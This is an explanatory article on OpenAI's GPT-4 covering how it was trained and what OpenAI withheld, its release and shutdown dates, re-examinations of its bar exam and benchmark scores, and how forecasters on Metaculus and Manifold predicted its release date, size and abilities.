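# GPT-4: its test scores, the forecasts made about it, and its part in the AI policy debate of 2023

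## What GPT-4 was and what OpenAI disclosed

GPT-4 was a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The San Francisco company OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023 as the successor to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of the chatbot ChatGPT. It took text and images as input and returned text. People had speculated about its size and release date for at least a year. OpenAI reported that it scored around the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam. Later in March 2023, an open letter called on laboratories to stop training more powerful models for six months. OpenAI replaced GPT-4 in ChatGPT in April 2025 and shut it down for developers on 23 October 2026, long after newer models had surpassed it.

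### How OpenAI trained it

The main public account of the model is OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which describes GPT-4 as a Transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A Transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and makes each prediction by weighing the tokens in its input against one another. Its predictions depend on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. A model's size is usually measured by how many parameters it has.

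Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, sets the network's parameters. The network receives a passage of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more likely. It repeats this step across an enormous number of documents.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Suppose the next word in a document is "bread". If the model gave that word a probability of 50%, the penalty is the natural logarithm of 1/0.5, or about 0.69. At 90%, the penalty is about 0.11. The loss is the average penalty over a long stretch of text, so a lower loss is better.

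Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb puts it at six operations per parameter for each token of training text, so a developer can spend more compute on a bigger network, on more text, or on both. Loss falls as compute rises, and it does so regularly enough to fit a curve:

L(C) = aC^b + c

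Here C is training compute, and c is the loss that would remain however much compute was used. Because b is negative, the first term shrinks as compute grows. OpenAI fitted this curve to small models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, it used the curve to predict the model's final loss on internal code that the company had kept out of the training data, and the prediction was very close.

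A pretrained model continues text, but it does not reliably answer questions or decline dangerous requests. To make GPT-4 better at both, OpenAI used a later training stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ryan Lowe, who co-led the company's work on making AI systems do what people want, explained the procedure to Kahn (2023) for the Fortune article *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says...*. People judged GPT-4's outputs, and OpenAI then trained the model towards answers that the company predicted these reviewers would like. This and other fine-tuning took about six months. Some of the feedback came from ChatGPT's users. OpenAI also had GPT-4 generate simulated conversations and used them in its training to reduce "hallucinations", which are false statements presented as fact.

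OpenAI automated part of the judging by using GPT-4 as a classifier. The classifier was given an answer from the model in training, a human-written rubric and usually the request that had prompted the answer. It sorted the answer into categories such as a refusal in the right style, an evasive refusal, or forbidden content. OpenAI used this classification as an extra reward signal, rewarding the model in training for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing harmless ones.

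RLHF seems to have changed the model's behavior more than its knowledge. OpenAI found that the pretrained model and the RLHF version did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions. Before RLHF, the probability the model gave to an answer generally matched how often that answer was right, but afterwards the match was much worse.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. MMLU, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. A benchmark score means less if the test questions were in the model's training data, a problem called contamination. OpenAI's staff searched GPT-4's training data for test questions and found that it accidentally included parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, so they left BIG-bench out of their results. The training data also contained a minority of the questions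 from the human exams. For these exams, they scored the model with and without those questions and reported the lower score. People outside the company could not repeat the search because they did not have the data.

### From training to shutdown

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, which describes the model's risks and its testing before release. The public first used the model on 7 February 2023, when Microsoft, OpenAI's closest partner, launched the chatbot Bing Chat on an early version that it called Prometheus. Microsoft did not confirm that the model was GPT-4 until OpenAI announced it five weeks later.

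On 14 March, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, subscribers to the paid plan ChatGPT Plus got access to GPT-4, with a usage cap that varied with demand. Free accounts did not get access. Businesses could buy access through the API, which lets outside software send requests to the model. The standard version could handle about 8,000 tokens at a time, and a special version about 32,000.

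Image input took longer to reach users. Kahn reported that at launch OpenAI offered it only through Be My Eyes, an app for people with impaired vision. ChatGPT Plus subscribers began to get it on 25 September 2023, more than six months after the announcement had presented GPT-4 as a model that accepts pictures. The system card did not cover image capabilities. The model that developers could call by the name "gpt-4" remained text-only, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4* page for developers.

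The name "GPT-4" also covered more than one model. OpenAI sold dated versions, called snapshots, the first two from March and June 2023. In November 2023 it added GPT-4 Turbo, which was cheaper and could take in 128,000 tokens at once. GPT-4o followed on 13 May 2024. OpenAI described it as having GPT-4-level intelligence but running much faster, and made it available to free users too. A test result for "GPT-4" therefore needs a date or snapshot name to be comparable with another.

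On 10 April 2025 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4 from ChatGPT on 30 April and replace it fully with GPT-4o. TechRadar's *Goodbye, ChatGPT-4* reported that OpenAI had removed the model. GPT-4o remained in ChatGPT until 13 February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

Developers could still use GPT-4 through the API for another year and a half. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page shows that the March 2023 snapshot, the model of the original launch, was shut down on 26 March 2026. On 22 April the company announced that the June 2023 snapshot, which developers by then reached under the name "gpt-4", would be shut down on 23 October together with GPT-4 Turbo. Batista (2026), in *Fim de uma era*, a report for the Brazilian site BIT magazine, confirmed on 27 October that OpenAI had shut them down. By November OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns no longer included GPT-4, but it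 still included two later snapshots of GPT-4o, with a date of 14 January 2027.

### What OpenAI kept back

The technical report is about a hundred pages long. OpenAI listed in one sentence what it would not disclose: the architecture (including the model's size), the hardware, the training compute, the construction of the dataset, and the training method. It gave two reasons, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

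OpenAI left out details even in the parts that look most open. Its graph of the loss prediction scales training compute so that GPT-4 equals 1, and it published no values for the constants a, b or c. Readers can see that the prediction worked, but not how much compute GPT-4 took. Outsiders have had to estimate the model's size and compute ever since. The nearest thing to an official hint came from Jakub Pachocki, an OpenAI researcher, who told Kahn, without giving figures, that GPT-4's greater accuracy seemed to come partly from its increased size and the larger amount of data in its pretraining.

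OpenAI disclosed that it trained GPT-4 on public material, such as text from the internet, and material licensed from other companies, and that nearly all of it dated from before the end of September 2021. It also described a filter that removed some erotic text before pretraining. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* entry, part of a university index of AI developers' transparency, gave the company a point for that description in 2024. OpenAI's developer page gives a later data cutoff, 1 December 2023, which is hard to reconcile with a model snapshot from June of that year.

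OpenAI had disclosed far more about its earlier models. In 2019 it published GPT-2's technical details and, some months later, its weights (the parameter values), so that anyone could run the model. In 2020 it withheld GPT-3's weights but still published the number of parameters (175 billion), the number of layers, the sources of the training text with the share of each, and the training compute. Readers could check these figures against one another. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, and six operations per parameter per token comes to about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, which agrees with the total in the GPT-3 paper. Readers can't do the same check for GPT-4, because OpenAI did not disclose its parameter count, number of training tokens, or training compute.

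Researchers objected within days. Kahn reported that Ben Schmidt, a vice president at Nomic AI, wrote on Twitter that the 98-page paper disclosed "*nothing*" about the contents of the training set. That was a slight exaggeration, given the few details above, but none of them would let anyone establish whether a particular document was in the data. Sasha Luccioni, a research scientist at Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, called GPT-4 a "dead end" for science because other researchers could not build on its improvements. Thomas Wolf, a Hugging Face co-founder, argued that OpenAI had become "a fully closed company" whose scientific communication resembled press releases for products. Other critics added that the secrecy made it harder to study the model's biases and safety. Luccioni and Wolf were not disinterested, since Hugging Face's business depends on open models.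 But their complaint is sound regardless, because a scientific claim is weak if nobody else can check it, and nobody outside OpenAI could check its assurances about contamination.

OpenAI's fullest defence came from Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist. He told Kahn that the main reason for withholding details was "a competitive environment" and that the company did not want commercial rivals to copy its achievement quickly. His safety argument was mostly about future models. As models became more capable and easier to use for harm, he said, it would be important to limit information about how companies had made them. In the technical report, OpenAI committed itself to independent auditing and said it planned to share further technical details with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

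Sutskever's ordering of the reasons is probably the honest one. The safety argument has some merit, since a full recipe for a dangerous model would help careless developers as well as careful ones, and a company that learns to keep secrets only once its models are dangerous may learn too late. But it explains some of the omissions poorly. A rival could have used a figure for GPT-4's training compute to estimate roughly how much to spend. The figure would have been almost useless to someone who wanted to misuse the model, and it would have helped forecasters and regulators. The safety argument is stronger for the training method and the weights, because releasing those, as critics wanted, carried a real risk.

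According to its release notes, OpenAI published weights again on 5 August 2025, when it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, whose names give their approximate size in billions of parameters. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's weights or size, even now that the model is off the market. The lack of public weights has had a more practical effect since the shutdown. A researcher who doubts a GPT-4 score from 2023 can no longer send the questions to the model through OpenAI's standard API, whereas anyone with a copy of GPT-2 can still run it and repeat a test from 2019. As far as anyone knows, GPT-4's weights still exist. When the model left ChatGPT, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would keep them on a special hard drive for historians.

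## Exam and benchmark scores, their re-tests and later models

OpenAI's best-known claim about GPT-4 was that it had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top tenth of test takers. Later checks have mostly supported the score itself, but it ranks that high only when compared with an unusually weak group of candidates.

### The bar exam

Many US states use the Uniform Bar Exam to decide who may practise law. It takes twelve hours over two days and is scored out of 400 points. Half of the points come from 200 multiple-choice questions, and the rest come from six essays and two longer exercises in which candidates draft a legal document from materials they are given. Each state sets its own pass mark, between 260 and 273.

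Two law professors, Daniel Martin Katz and Michael James Bommarito, not OpenAI, ran the bar exam with two colleagues from Casetext, a legal AI company. Some of the team also belonged to CodeX, Stanford's centre for legal informatics. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 answered 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, against 68% for the average student and 49.2% for ChatGPT. GPT-4 beat the students in five of seven subjects and trailed them in constitutional law and torts. The researchers graded its written answers at 4.2 points out of 6, where 4 is generally a pass. Their one change to the format was to give GPT-4 each part of a question separately, because this had produced more detailed answers in early trials. OpenAI reported a total score of 298, and the final version of the paper gives 297. GPT-3.5 scored 213.

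The ranking is much less well supported. The National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the exam, does not publish percentiles, and OpenAI cited no source for its "~90th". The figure matches one in a footnote to the March 2023 draft of the Katz paper. According to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), the researchers compared GPT-4 with the people who took the Illinois bar exam in February 2019.

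February candidates were a poor comparison group for GPT-4's bar exam score. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, pointed out that most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July. On the Illinois charts, the median candidate scored about 264 in February and about 282 in July, so GPT-4's score of 298 ranks much higher in February. Against July candidates, it falls to about the 68th percentile.

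July candidates include repeaters too, about 23% of them nationally. Nobody publishes the full distribution of first-time scores, so Martínez estimated it. He assumed that the scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve and took its mean, 287.6, from official figures. He then worked out the standard deviation, a measure of spread, from New York's pass mark and pass rate:

σ = (x − μ) / z

Here x is the pass mark, μ is the mean, and z is the point on a standard normal curve where the area to the left equals the share of candidates who failed. On this curve GPT-4 is at about the 62nd percentile, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 34 points. Finally, Martínez removed everyone below 270, the most common pass mark, to compare GPT-4 with people who had qualified.

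| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written part |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | ~90th | ~95th | ~69th |
| July candidates | ~68th | ~86th | ~48th |
| First-time candidates (estimate) | ~62nd | ~79th | ~42nd |
| Those who passed (estimate) | ~48th or ~45th | ~69th | ~15th |

Martínez's abstract puts GPT-4 at the 48th percentile of those who passed, but his results section puts it at the 45th. Different pass marks may explain the difference, since repeating his calculation gives about 45 with a pass mark of 270 and about 48 with New York's pass mark of 266.

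The 15th percentile for GPT-4's written work is probably too low. Martínez calculated it by dropping every written score below 135, half of a passing total of 270, and GPT-4 scored 140. But states add the two halves of the exam together, so a candidate can write weak essays and still pass by doing well on multiple choice. Including those candidates would raise GPT-4's percentile. The 42nd percentile among first-time candidates is a safer figure, and it puts GPT-4's written work a little below average.

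All of these percentiles depend on the essay marks, which are open to doubt. When Martínez repeated the multiple-choice part over 50 runs, he got 75.6%, almost the same as the original result, but he could not confirm the essay marks in the same way. Official graders train for the job, have a detailed scoring guide for each question, and mark a shared set of 30 essays blind to make sure that their standards agree. Katz's team did none of this. Two of its members compared GPT-4's answers with "representative good answers" that states publish, and it is unclear what marks those answers had received. A small error would matter, since nine fewer points on the written part would move GPT-4 from the 48th percentile to the 31st among July candidates on that part.

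Katz and Bommarito stood by the 90th percentile figure. They told Reuters it was conservative because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the pandemic, which may have set law students back. In their paper they add that they graded cautiously and that peers who saw sample answers gave marks at least as high. These points do not address the objection about February. Martínez's July chart also predates the pandemic, since Illinois stopped publishing such charts in 2019, and GPT-4 still ranks at about the 68th percentile on it.

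GPT-4's pass on the bar exam still stands. It scored 158 points on the multiple-choice part, so it needed 112 out of 200 on the written part to reach 270, and its graders gave it 140. Martínez accepts that the essay marks would have to be wildly wrong to change the outcome. But he doubts that the exam measures what lawyers do, and he notes that an exam that is closed-book for people is in effect open-book for a model trained on so much text.

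### How OpenAI ran the other exams

For the other exams, OpenAI used recent official papers or practice papers it had bought. For most multiple-choice sections, its staff adjusted their method on one paper, then ran a second, held-out paper once for the final score. Each prompt contained worked examples from a similar exam, and GPT-4 generated an explanation before choosing a letter. For formal essays, it produced one answer to each question, and one or two experienced graders marked it. OpenAI used three snapshots of the model across the exams, and it reran two mathematics papers after finding a bug that had limited the length of responses.

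RLHF barely changed GPT-4's average multiple-choice score, which rose from 73.7% to 74.0%, but some individual scores changed much more. The score on AP Microeconomics, an exam for US high-school students, fell from 90.0% to 76.7%, and that on a chemistry olympiad paper rose from 51.7% to 63.3%. These papers had only 30 and 60 questions respectively, so chance could explain much of the change.

If GPT-4's exam ability came mainly from pretraining, the obvious worry is that the pretraining data contained the exam questions. OpenAI checked for this by removing the spaces and symbols from each question, picking three random 50-character strings from it, and searching the training data for them. It counted a question as contaminated if any of the three matched.

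The search found no bar exam questions, and the essay questions come from July 2022, ten months after nearly all of GPT-4's training text ends. *Caveat Lector* (2024), a critique of language models in legal practice, mistakenly objects that OpenAI's documentation does not show whether anyone checked the bar exam. The technical report's appendix gives the figure as 0%, and Katz and colleagues describe working with OpenAI on the check.

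Other tests overlapped heavily with the training data. OpenAI found 39% of the questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, in that data, but GPT-4 did worse on those (64%) than on the rest (84%). Leaving out the overlapping questions would have raised its score from 163 to 169. About 92% of an AP English Literature exam was in the data, and GPT-4 still got only 2 out of 5. Memorised questions therefore can't account for most of the results. But the search would have missed reworded questions, and OpenAI did not check the RLHF data.

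### Strong and weak scores

OpenAI's results were very uneven, which the bar exam headline hid.

| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice, 57 subjects) | 86.4% | 70.0% |
| GSM-8K (grade-school mathematics) | 92.0% | 57.1% |
| HumanEval (short Python programs) | 67.0% | 48.1% |
| US biology olympiad, semifinal | 99th–100th percentile | 31st–33rd percentile |
| AP English Literature | 8th–22nd percentile | 8th–22nd percentile |
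| AMC 10 (school mathematics contest) | 6th–12th percentile | 10th–19th percentile |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | below 5th percentile | below 5th percentile |
| Leetcode, hard problems | 3 of 45 | 0 of 45 |

The MMLU result was a large advance, since the best earlier system had reached 75.2%. The GSM-8K result counts for less because OpenAI had mixed part of that benchmark's training set into GPT-4's pretraining data. Almost none of the test questions were in the data, but OpenAI advised readers to treat the score as something between a test on unfamiliar material and a test the model had trained for. For HumanEval, where OpenAI had forecast some of the results, 25% of the problems were in the training data, but leaving them out lowered the score only to 65.6%.

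GPT-4 did best on questions that called for knowledge or a short calculation, and badly on problems that took a chain of unfamiliar steps. It solved 31 of 41 easy Leetcode programming problems, 21 of 80 medium ones and 3 of 45 hard ones. On the AMC 10 it got 5 of 25 questions right, which is the average result of guessing among five options.

GPT-4's Codeforces rating of 392 may understate its skill at competitive programming. OpenAI took ten recent contests, gave the model ten attempts at each problem, and simulated each contest 100 times. In about half of the simulations GPT-4 solved no problems, which counted as a rating of zero and lowered the average. Its highest rating in a single contest was about 1,300.

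Outside researchers confirmed that GPT-4 did well on knowledge exams. *Comparison of the Performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4* covers three written papers from the German medical licensing examination. GPT-4 answered 85% of the questions correctly and GPT-3.5 answered 58%, just under the general pass mark of 60%. The students averaged 76%.

### "Sparks of AGI" and two harder tests

Eight days after the launch, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), based on experiments with an early, text-only version of GPT-4. Benchmarks might have leaked into the training data, so they mostly invented their own tasks. They asked the model to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for describing diagrams, and to work out how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. They concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an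 early and incomplete form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with broad abilities at or above human level. They also reported failures, especially in tasks that required planning.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that nobody could test the claim without access to the training data. Maarten Sap, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told the New York Times that companies were using the format of a research paper for publicity. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest backer, and outsiders could not use the version of GPT-4 that Microsoft's researchers had tested.

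The critics were right about the method, because a striking example shows that a model can do something once but not how often it succeeds. Bubeck's team at Microsoft described its own approach as subjective and informal. Some later writers dropped that caution. *Comparing and assessing four AI chatbots' competence in economics* repeats the team's summary almost word for word and presents it as something "a large study" had shown.

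ConceptARC, a set of visual puzzles that Arseny Moskvichev, Victor Odouard and Melanie Mitchell published in 2023, measures how often a solver succeeds on unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles cover 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". The researchers kept them easy for people, who solved 91% of them. GPT-4, which received the grids as text, solved about a third, even after Mitchell's group had improved the instructions. To test whether the text format put the model at a disadvantage, the group gave some of the simplest puzzles as pictures to a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. It did worse than the text version.

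Another way to rule out memorised answers is to ask about events that haven't happened yet. Schoenegger and Park (2023), in *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, entered GPT-4 in a three-month tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, which ran from July to October 2023 and had 843 participants. They used the 23 yes-or-no questions, such as whether India's Chandrayaan-3 mission would land a rover on the moon. They told GPT-4 to act as an expert forecaster, gave it the background text from the site, and recorded one probability per question. They compared each probability with the median human forecast at the end of the same day.

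They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

B = (f − o)²

A forecast of 70% for an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. GPT-4 averaged 0.20 and the human crowd 0.07. The crowd was closer to the truth on 18 of the 23 questions.

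GPT-4 did slightly better than a constant forecast of 50%, though it is usually said to have done no better. With 23 questions, the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.23). Its deficit against the human crowd was too large to explain by chance (p = 0.003). Some of that deficit probably arose because GPT-4's training data largely ended in 2021, while the human forecasters could read current news. The weakness outlasted GPT-4's first year. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), a test on 464 Metaculus questions, notes that a year earlier language models had still struggled to come close to the crowd's accuracy.

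### GPT-4 against the models of 2026

MMLU leaves little room above GPT-4's 86.4%, so researchers now compare models on harder tests. One is GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. When David Rein and colleagues introduced GPQA in 2023, their best result with GPT-4 was about 39%, and guessing would have given 25%. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of work by the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that OpenAI's o3 could reach 75% in January 2025 for an average of $0.30 a question. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna got roughly the same score for $0.0004 a question, according to Tabarrok (2026) in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*.

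That example starts from o3. The best price comparison for GPT-4's level of ability uses MMLU. EconoTimes' *Epoch AI Data Show a 99.5% Drop in Prices* compares the listed prices of models that score at least 86 on MMLU, from March 2023 to February 2025. The first price is almost certainly GPT-4's, because the threshold and the starting month both fit it. At launch OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4. A 99.5% drop means that the same number of tokens cost one two-hundredth as much after 23 months, so the price fell by a factor of about 16 per year.

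Epoch AI's broader estimate is close to that. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) estimates that the cost of a given score has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, across five benchmarks. Cost per score is a better measure than price per token, because newer models often reason at length before answering and so use many more tokens. But the rate depends heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about 3-fold a year on one mathematics contest to 1,000-fold for token prices at some levels of performance.

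The evaluation group METR measures a model's ability on longer tasks by its time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's researchers time experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and run each model on the same tasks. They then fit a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and the horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. In METR's original data, as tabulated in *AI Doubling Rate*, GPT-3.5 had a horizon of 36 seconds and GPT-4 had one of about five minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) puts o3 at around 110 minutes, about twenty times GPT-4's horizon.

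By 2026 METR's tasks were becoming too short to measure the best models. In May METR warned on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. A horizon measured with the new tasks is therefore not directly comparable with GPT-4's five minutes. GPT-4 is certainly much further behind the best models of late 2026 than it was behind o3, but the exact gap is unknown.

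Newsroom America reports that later models kept improving at tasks whose results can be checked automatically but remained weaker at tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

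## Forecasts of GPT-4's release date, size and abilities

People began forecasting GPT-4's release date, size and abilities long before anyone outside OpenAI could test it. Many posted numerical forecasts on the websites Metaculus and Manifold. OpenAI also made a forecast, using data from its smaller models.

### How Metaculus and Manifold produce a probability

Metaculus users enter a probability on yes-or-no questions and a range of likely values on questions about quantities. The site combines these into a community prediction, which is roughly the median, with more weight on recent forecasts. If three users enter 60%, 70% and 95%, the median is 70%, so one extreme forecast has little effect. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes another figure, the Metaculus Prediction, which gives more weight to users who have been right before.

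Manifold is a prediction market that uses play money. A "yes" share pays one unit if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a share costs 0.60, a trader who thinks the event has a 70% chance expects to gain 0.10 per share and buys, which pushes the price up. A trader who thinks the chance is 50% bets on "no", which pushes the price down. The current price therefore serves as the market's estimate of the event's probability.

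Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/24/23* (2023) reports that the forecasting researcher Nikos Bosse compared Metaculus and Manifold on 64 questions. Metaculus had an average Brier score of 0.084 and Manifold 0.107 (lower is better), and Metaculus did better on 48 of the questions. More people used Metaculus, and Bosse did not adjust for crowd size, so the result doesn't prove that pooling forecasts works better than trading.

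AI questions seem to be harder to forecast than most. Metaculus had an average score of 0.160 on them (lower is better), while someone who knew only how often such questions resolve as "yes" would have scored 0.248. Alexander notes that Metaculus beat this kind of simple baseline by less on AI than on other subjects.

### The release date

OpenAI had released GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, so some people expected GPT-4 in 2021. By late 2022 it was rumoured for early 2023, which was right. *How well did Manifold predict GPT-4?*, written by a Manifold employee, describes how the odds moved. At the end of 2022 traders were confident of a quick release, but they became less so in the new year. The odds rose in February, when Microsoft launched Bing Chat and people speculated that it ran on GPT-4. They jumped again after 9 March, when Andreas Braun, chief technology officer of Microsoft Germany,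 said at an event that the release was imminent. OpenAI announced GPT-4 five days later.

The jump shows that traders responded to news, but it took little foresight to believe Braun. Metaculus' *In 2023 will OpenAI release GPT-4?* ended at 99.9%, from 151 forecasters. That figure is even less informative, because a question that stays open until the answer is obvious will usually end near certainty.

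Some traders may have had inside information. At two gatherings in San Francisco, the Manifold employee met people who claimed to be trading on it. One of them had reportedly bet everything on a release by a certain date and lost when OpenAI delayed the launch. Manifold's accounts were anonymous, so the employee could not tell whether these people had placed the large "yes" bets that stood out in February.

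The employee also saw a reason to doubt that an insider caused the February spikes. Buying many shares at once drives up the price, so the buyer pays more for the later ones. An insider would have made more by placing a limit order, an offer to buy at a fixed price, just above the current odds and waiting for others to sell. The spikes look more like the work of impatient traders than of someone carefully using secret information, though an insider could also have been impatient.

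Traders did worse at predicting whether Bing already ran on GPT-4. It did, but the market stayed at around 50–60% until Microsoft confirmed it. A forecast of 55% for something true has a Brier score of 0.20, only slightly better than the 0.25 for answering 50%. Members of the public with access to Bing had been able to question the model for five weeks without settling the matter. The Manifold employee credited OpenAI with hiding this well.

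### Size and training compute

The most famous forecast of GPT-4's size was far too high. In August 2021 Andrew Feldman, chief executive of the chip company Cerebras, told Wired that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters, citing conversations with OpenAI. Charts comparing this figure with GPT-3's 175 billion later spread on social media. Sam Altman dismissed the rumour in January 2023 and warned that people were "begging to be disappointed".

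Metaculus users came much closer on training compute, but they had time to learn from the release. *How many FLOPS will be used to train GPT-4* (Tamay, 2022) opened in January 2022 and drew 43 forecasters. Their closing forecast was 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and Metaculus resolved the question at 2.1 × 10^25 in October 2023, seven months after the launch. The resolved value is an outside estimate and is about 67 times GPT-3's compute.

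On Metaculus' *If GPT-4 is announced before 2025, how many parameters will it have*, 70 forecasters reached a closing median of about 1.77 trillion, and the middle half of the combined forecast ran from 1.68 to 1.85 trillion. Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous. Such a narrow range for a secret number suggests that forecasters were repeating a leak from June 2023, when the programmer George Hotz said on a podcast that GPT-4 consisted of eight parts with 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in total. The closing median reflects what people had heard by then, so it can't be used to judge what they expected before 14 March.

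Two totals have circulated since the launch:

- **1 trillion.** The news site Semafor gave this figure in March 2023, in an article on OpenAI's history that drew on unnamed people familiar with the company. It did not break the number down, so there is nothing to check it against.
- **1.8 trillion.** The research firm SemiAnalysis published this figure in July 2023, again without naming its sources. It described a "mixture of experts", a network with many sub-networks that sends each token through only a few of them. By its account there were 16 experts, and about 280 billion parameters were active for any one token.

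SemiAnalysis also reported about 13 trillion training tokens. The rule of six operations per active parameter per token gives 6 × 280 billion × 13 trillion, or about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the value at which Metaculus resolved its compute question. The rule leaves out the other parameters because they are not used for that token. The leaked figures are consistent with each other, but the compute estimate behind the Metaculus value probably drew on the same leak, so it does not confirm the leak.

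Hotz and SemiAnalysis disagree on the number of experts but almost agree on the total number of parameters. In March 2024 Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI used, also said OpenAI's latest model had about 1.8 trillion parameters. He did not name the model, and he may have been repeating a public figure. On balance 1.8 trillion is the better estimate, but OpenAI has confirmed neither figure.

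Metaculus was right not to settle its question on GPT-4's parameter count, though it is odd that it accepted an outside estimate for compute. According to Astral Codex Ten, the betting site Polymarket opened a market on the parameter count about a month before the launch, and it too had no official number to settle it with.

### What people expected it to do

One of Manifold's most popular GPT-4 markets was also one of its worst failures. It asked whether the model would solve the "Monty Fall" problem, a variant of a famous puzzle. In the original, Monty Hall, a contestant picks one of three doors. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens a losing door, and the contestant does better to switch to the remaining one. In Monty Fall the host slips and opens a door by accident, and it happens to be a losing one. Switching then makes no difference:

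- The first choice is right a third of the time, and the accident then always reveals a losing door. This case has a probability of 1/3.
- The first choice is wrong two thirds of the time, and the accident then reveals a losing door only half the time. This case also has a probability of 1/3.

Traders became steadily more confident that GPT-4 would solve this problem, partly because Bing had solved it in its "precise" mode and many of them expected GPT-4 to be stronger than Bing. GPT-4 failed. Users reported runs of seven and ten attempts without a correct answer, although one found that asking the model whether it was sure fixed the answer every time. Bing and GPT-4 were essentially the same model, so the difference probably came from the instructions and settings around it. Whether GPT-4 could solve the problem depended on how it was set up and prompted.

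Before the release, the blogger nostalgebraist (2022) made a similar point in *gpt-4 prediction*, arguing that a model's apparent ability often depends on the exact task and wording, and that abilities appear in an order that has little to do with how hard they seem to people. nostalgebraist had considered answering "Morse code" in a thread on the forum LessWrong about the least impressive thing GPT-4 would be unable to do. Earlier GPT models could not handle Morse code, but nostalgebraist had no reason to think that GPT-4 in particular would fail and so did not enter the prediction.

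nostalgebraist predicted instead that GPT-4 would not be very useful. For at least a year after its commercial release, businesses would use it for roughly the same work as GPT-3, such as marketing copy and some coding help, and in roughly the same amounts. The argument was that nobody knew how to apply such models. nostalgebraist compared OpenAI to a company that sells nuclear fission through a panel of thousands of unlabelled knobs and leaves customers to design the reactor. RLHF would only hide the difficulty, by making the model play an assistant that seemed to know its own uses.

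The post's prediction can be checked against OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI expected dramatic revenue growth in 2023 and 2024, and nostalgebraist wrote that, barring edge cases, either that projection or the prediction would come true, but not both. By the end of 2023, OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $1 billion a year, so the prediction was wrong about how much people would use GPT-4. It was more accurate about how they would use it. A year after the launch, people still used GPT-4 largely for writing and coding, and it had not transformed whole industries.

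Gary Marcus, who later criticised the "Sparks" paper, made more accurate predictions in December 2022. He expected GPT-4 to keep inventing facts, to reason unreliably, and to fall short of AGI. OpenAI acknowledged at launch that the model "hallucinates" and makes reasoning errors, though it scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on the company's factuality tests. Marcus was right, but his predictions would also have come true for a much weaker model or a considerably stronger one.

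Forecasts of benchmark scores are easier to grade. The blog Planned Obsolescence reviewed a contest that the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran in mid-2021. Experienced forecasters predicted the best scores any model would reach by June 2022. They expected 57% on MMLU, and the result was 68%. On MATH, a set of difficult high-school contest problems, they expected about 13% and considered anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the result was 50%. Steinhardt himself had expected an even lower MATH score than the forecasters did.

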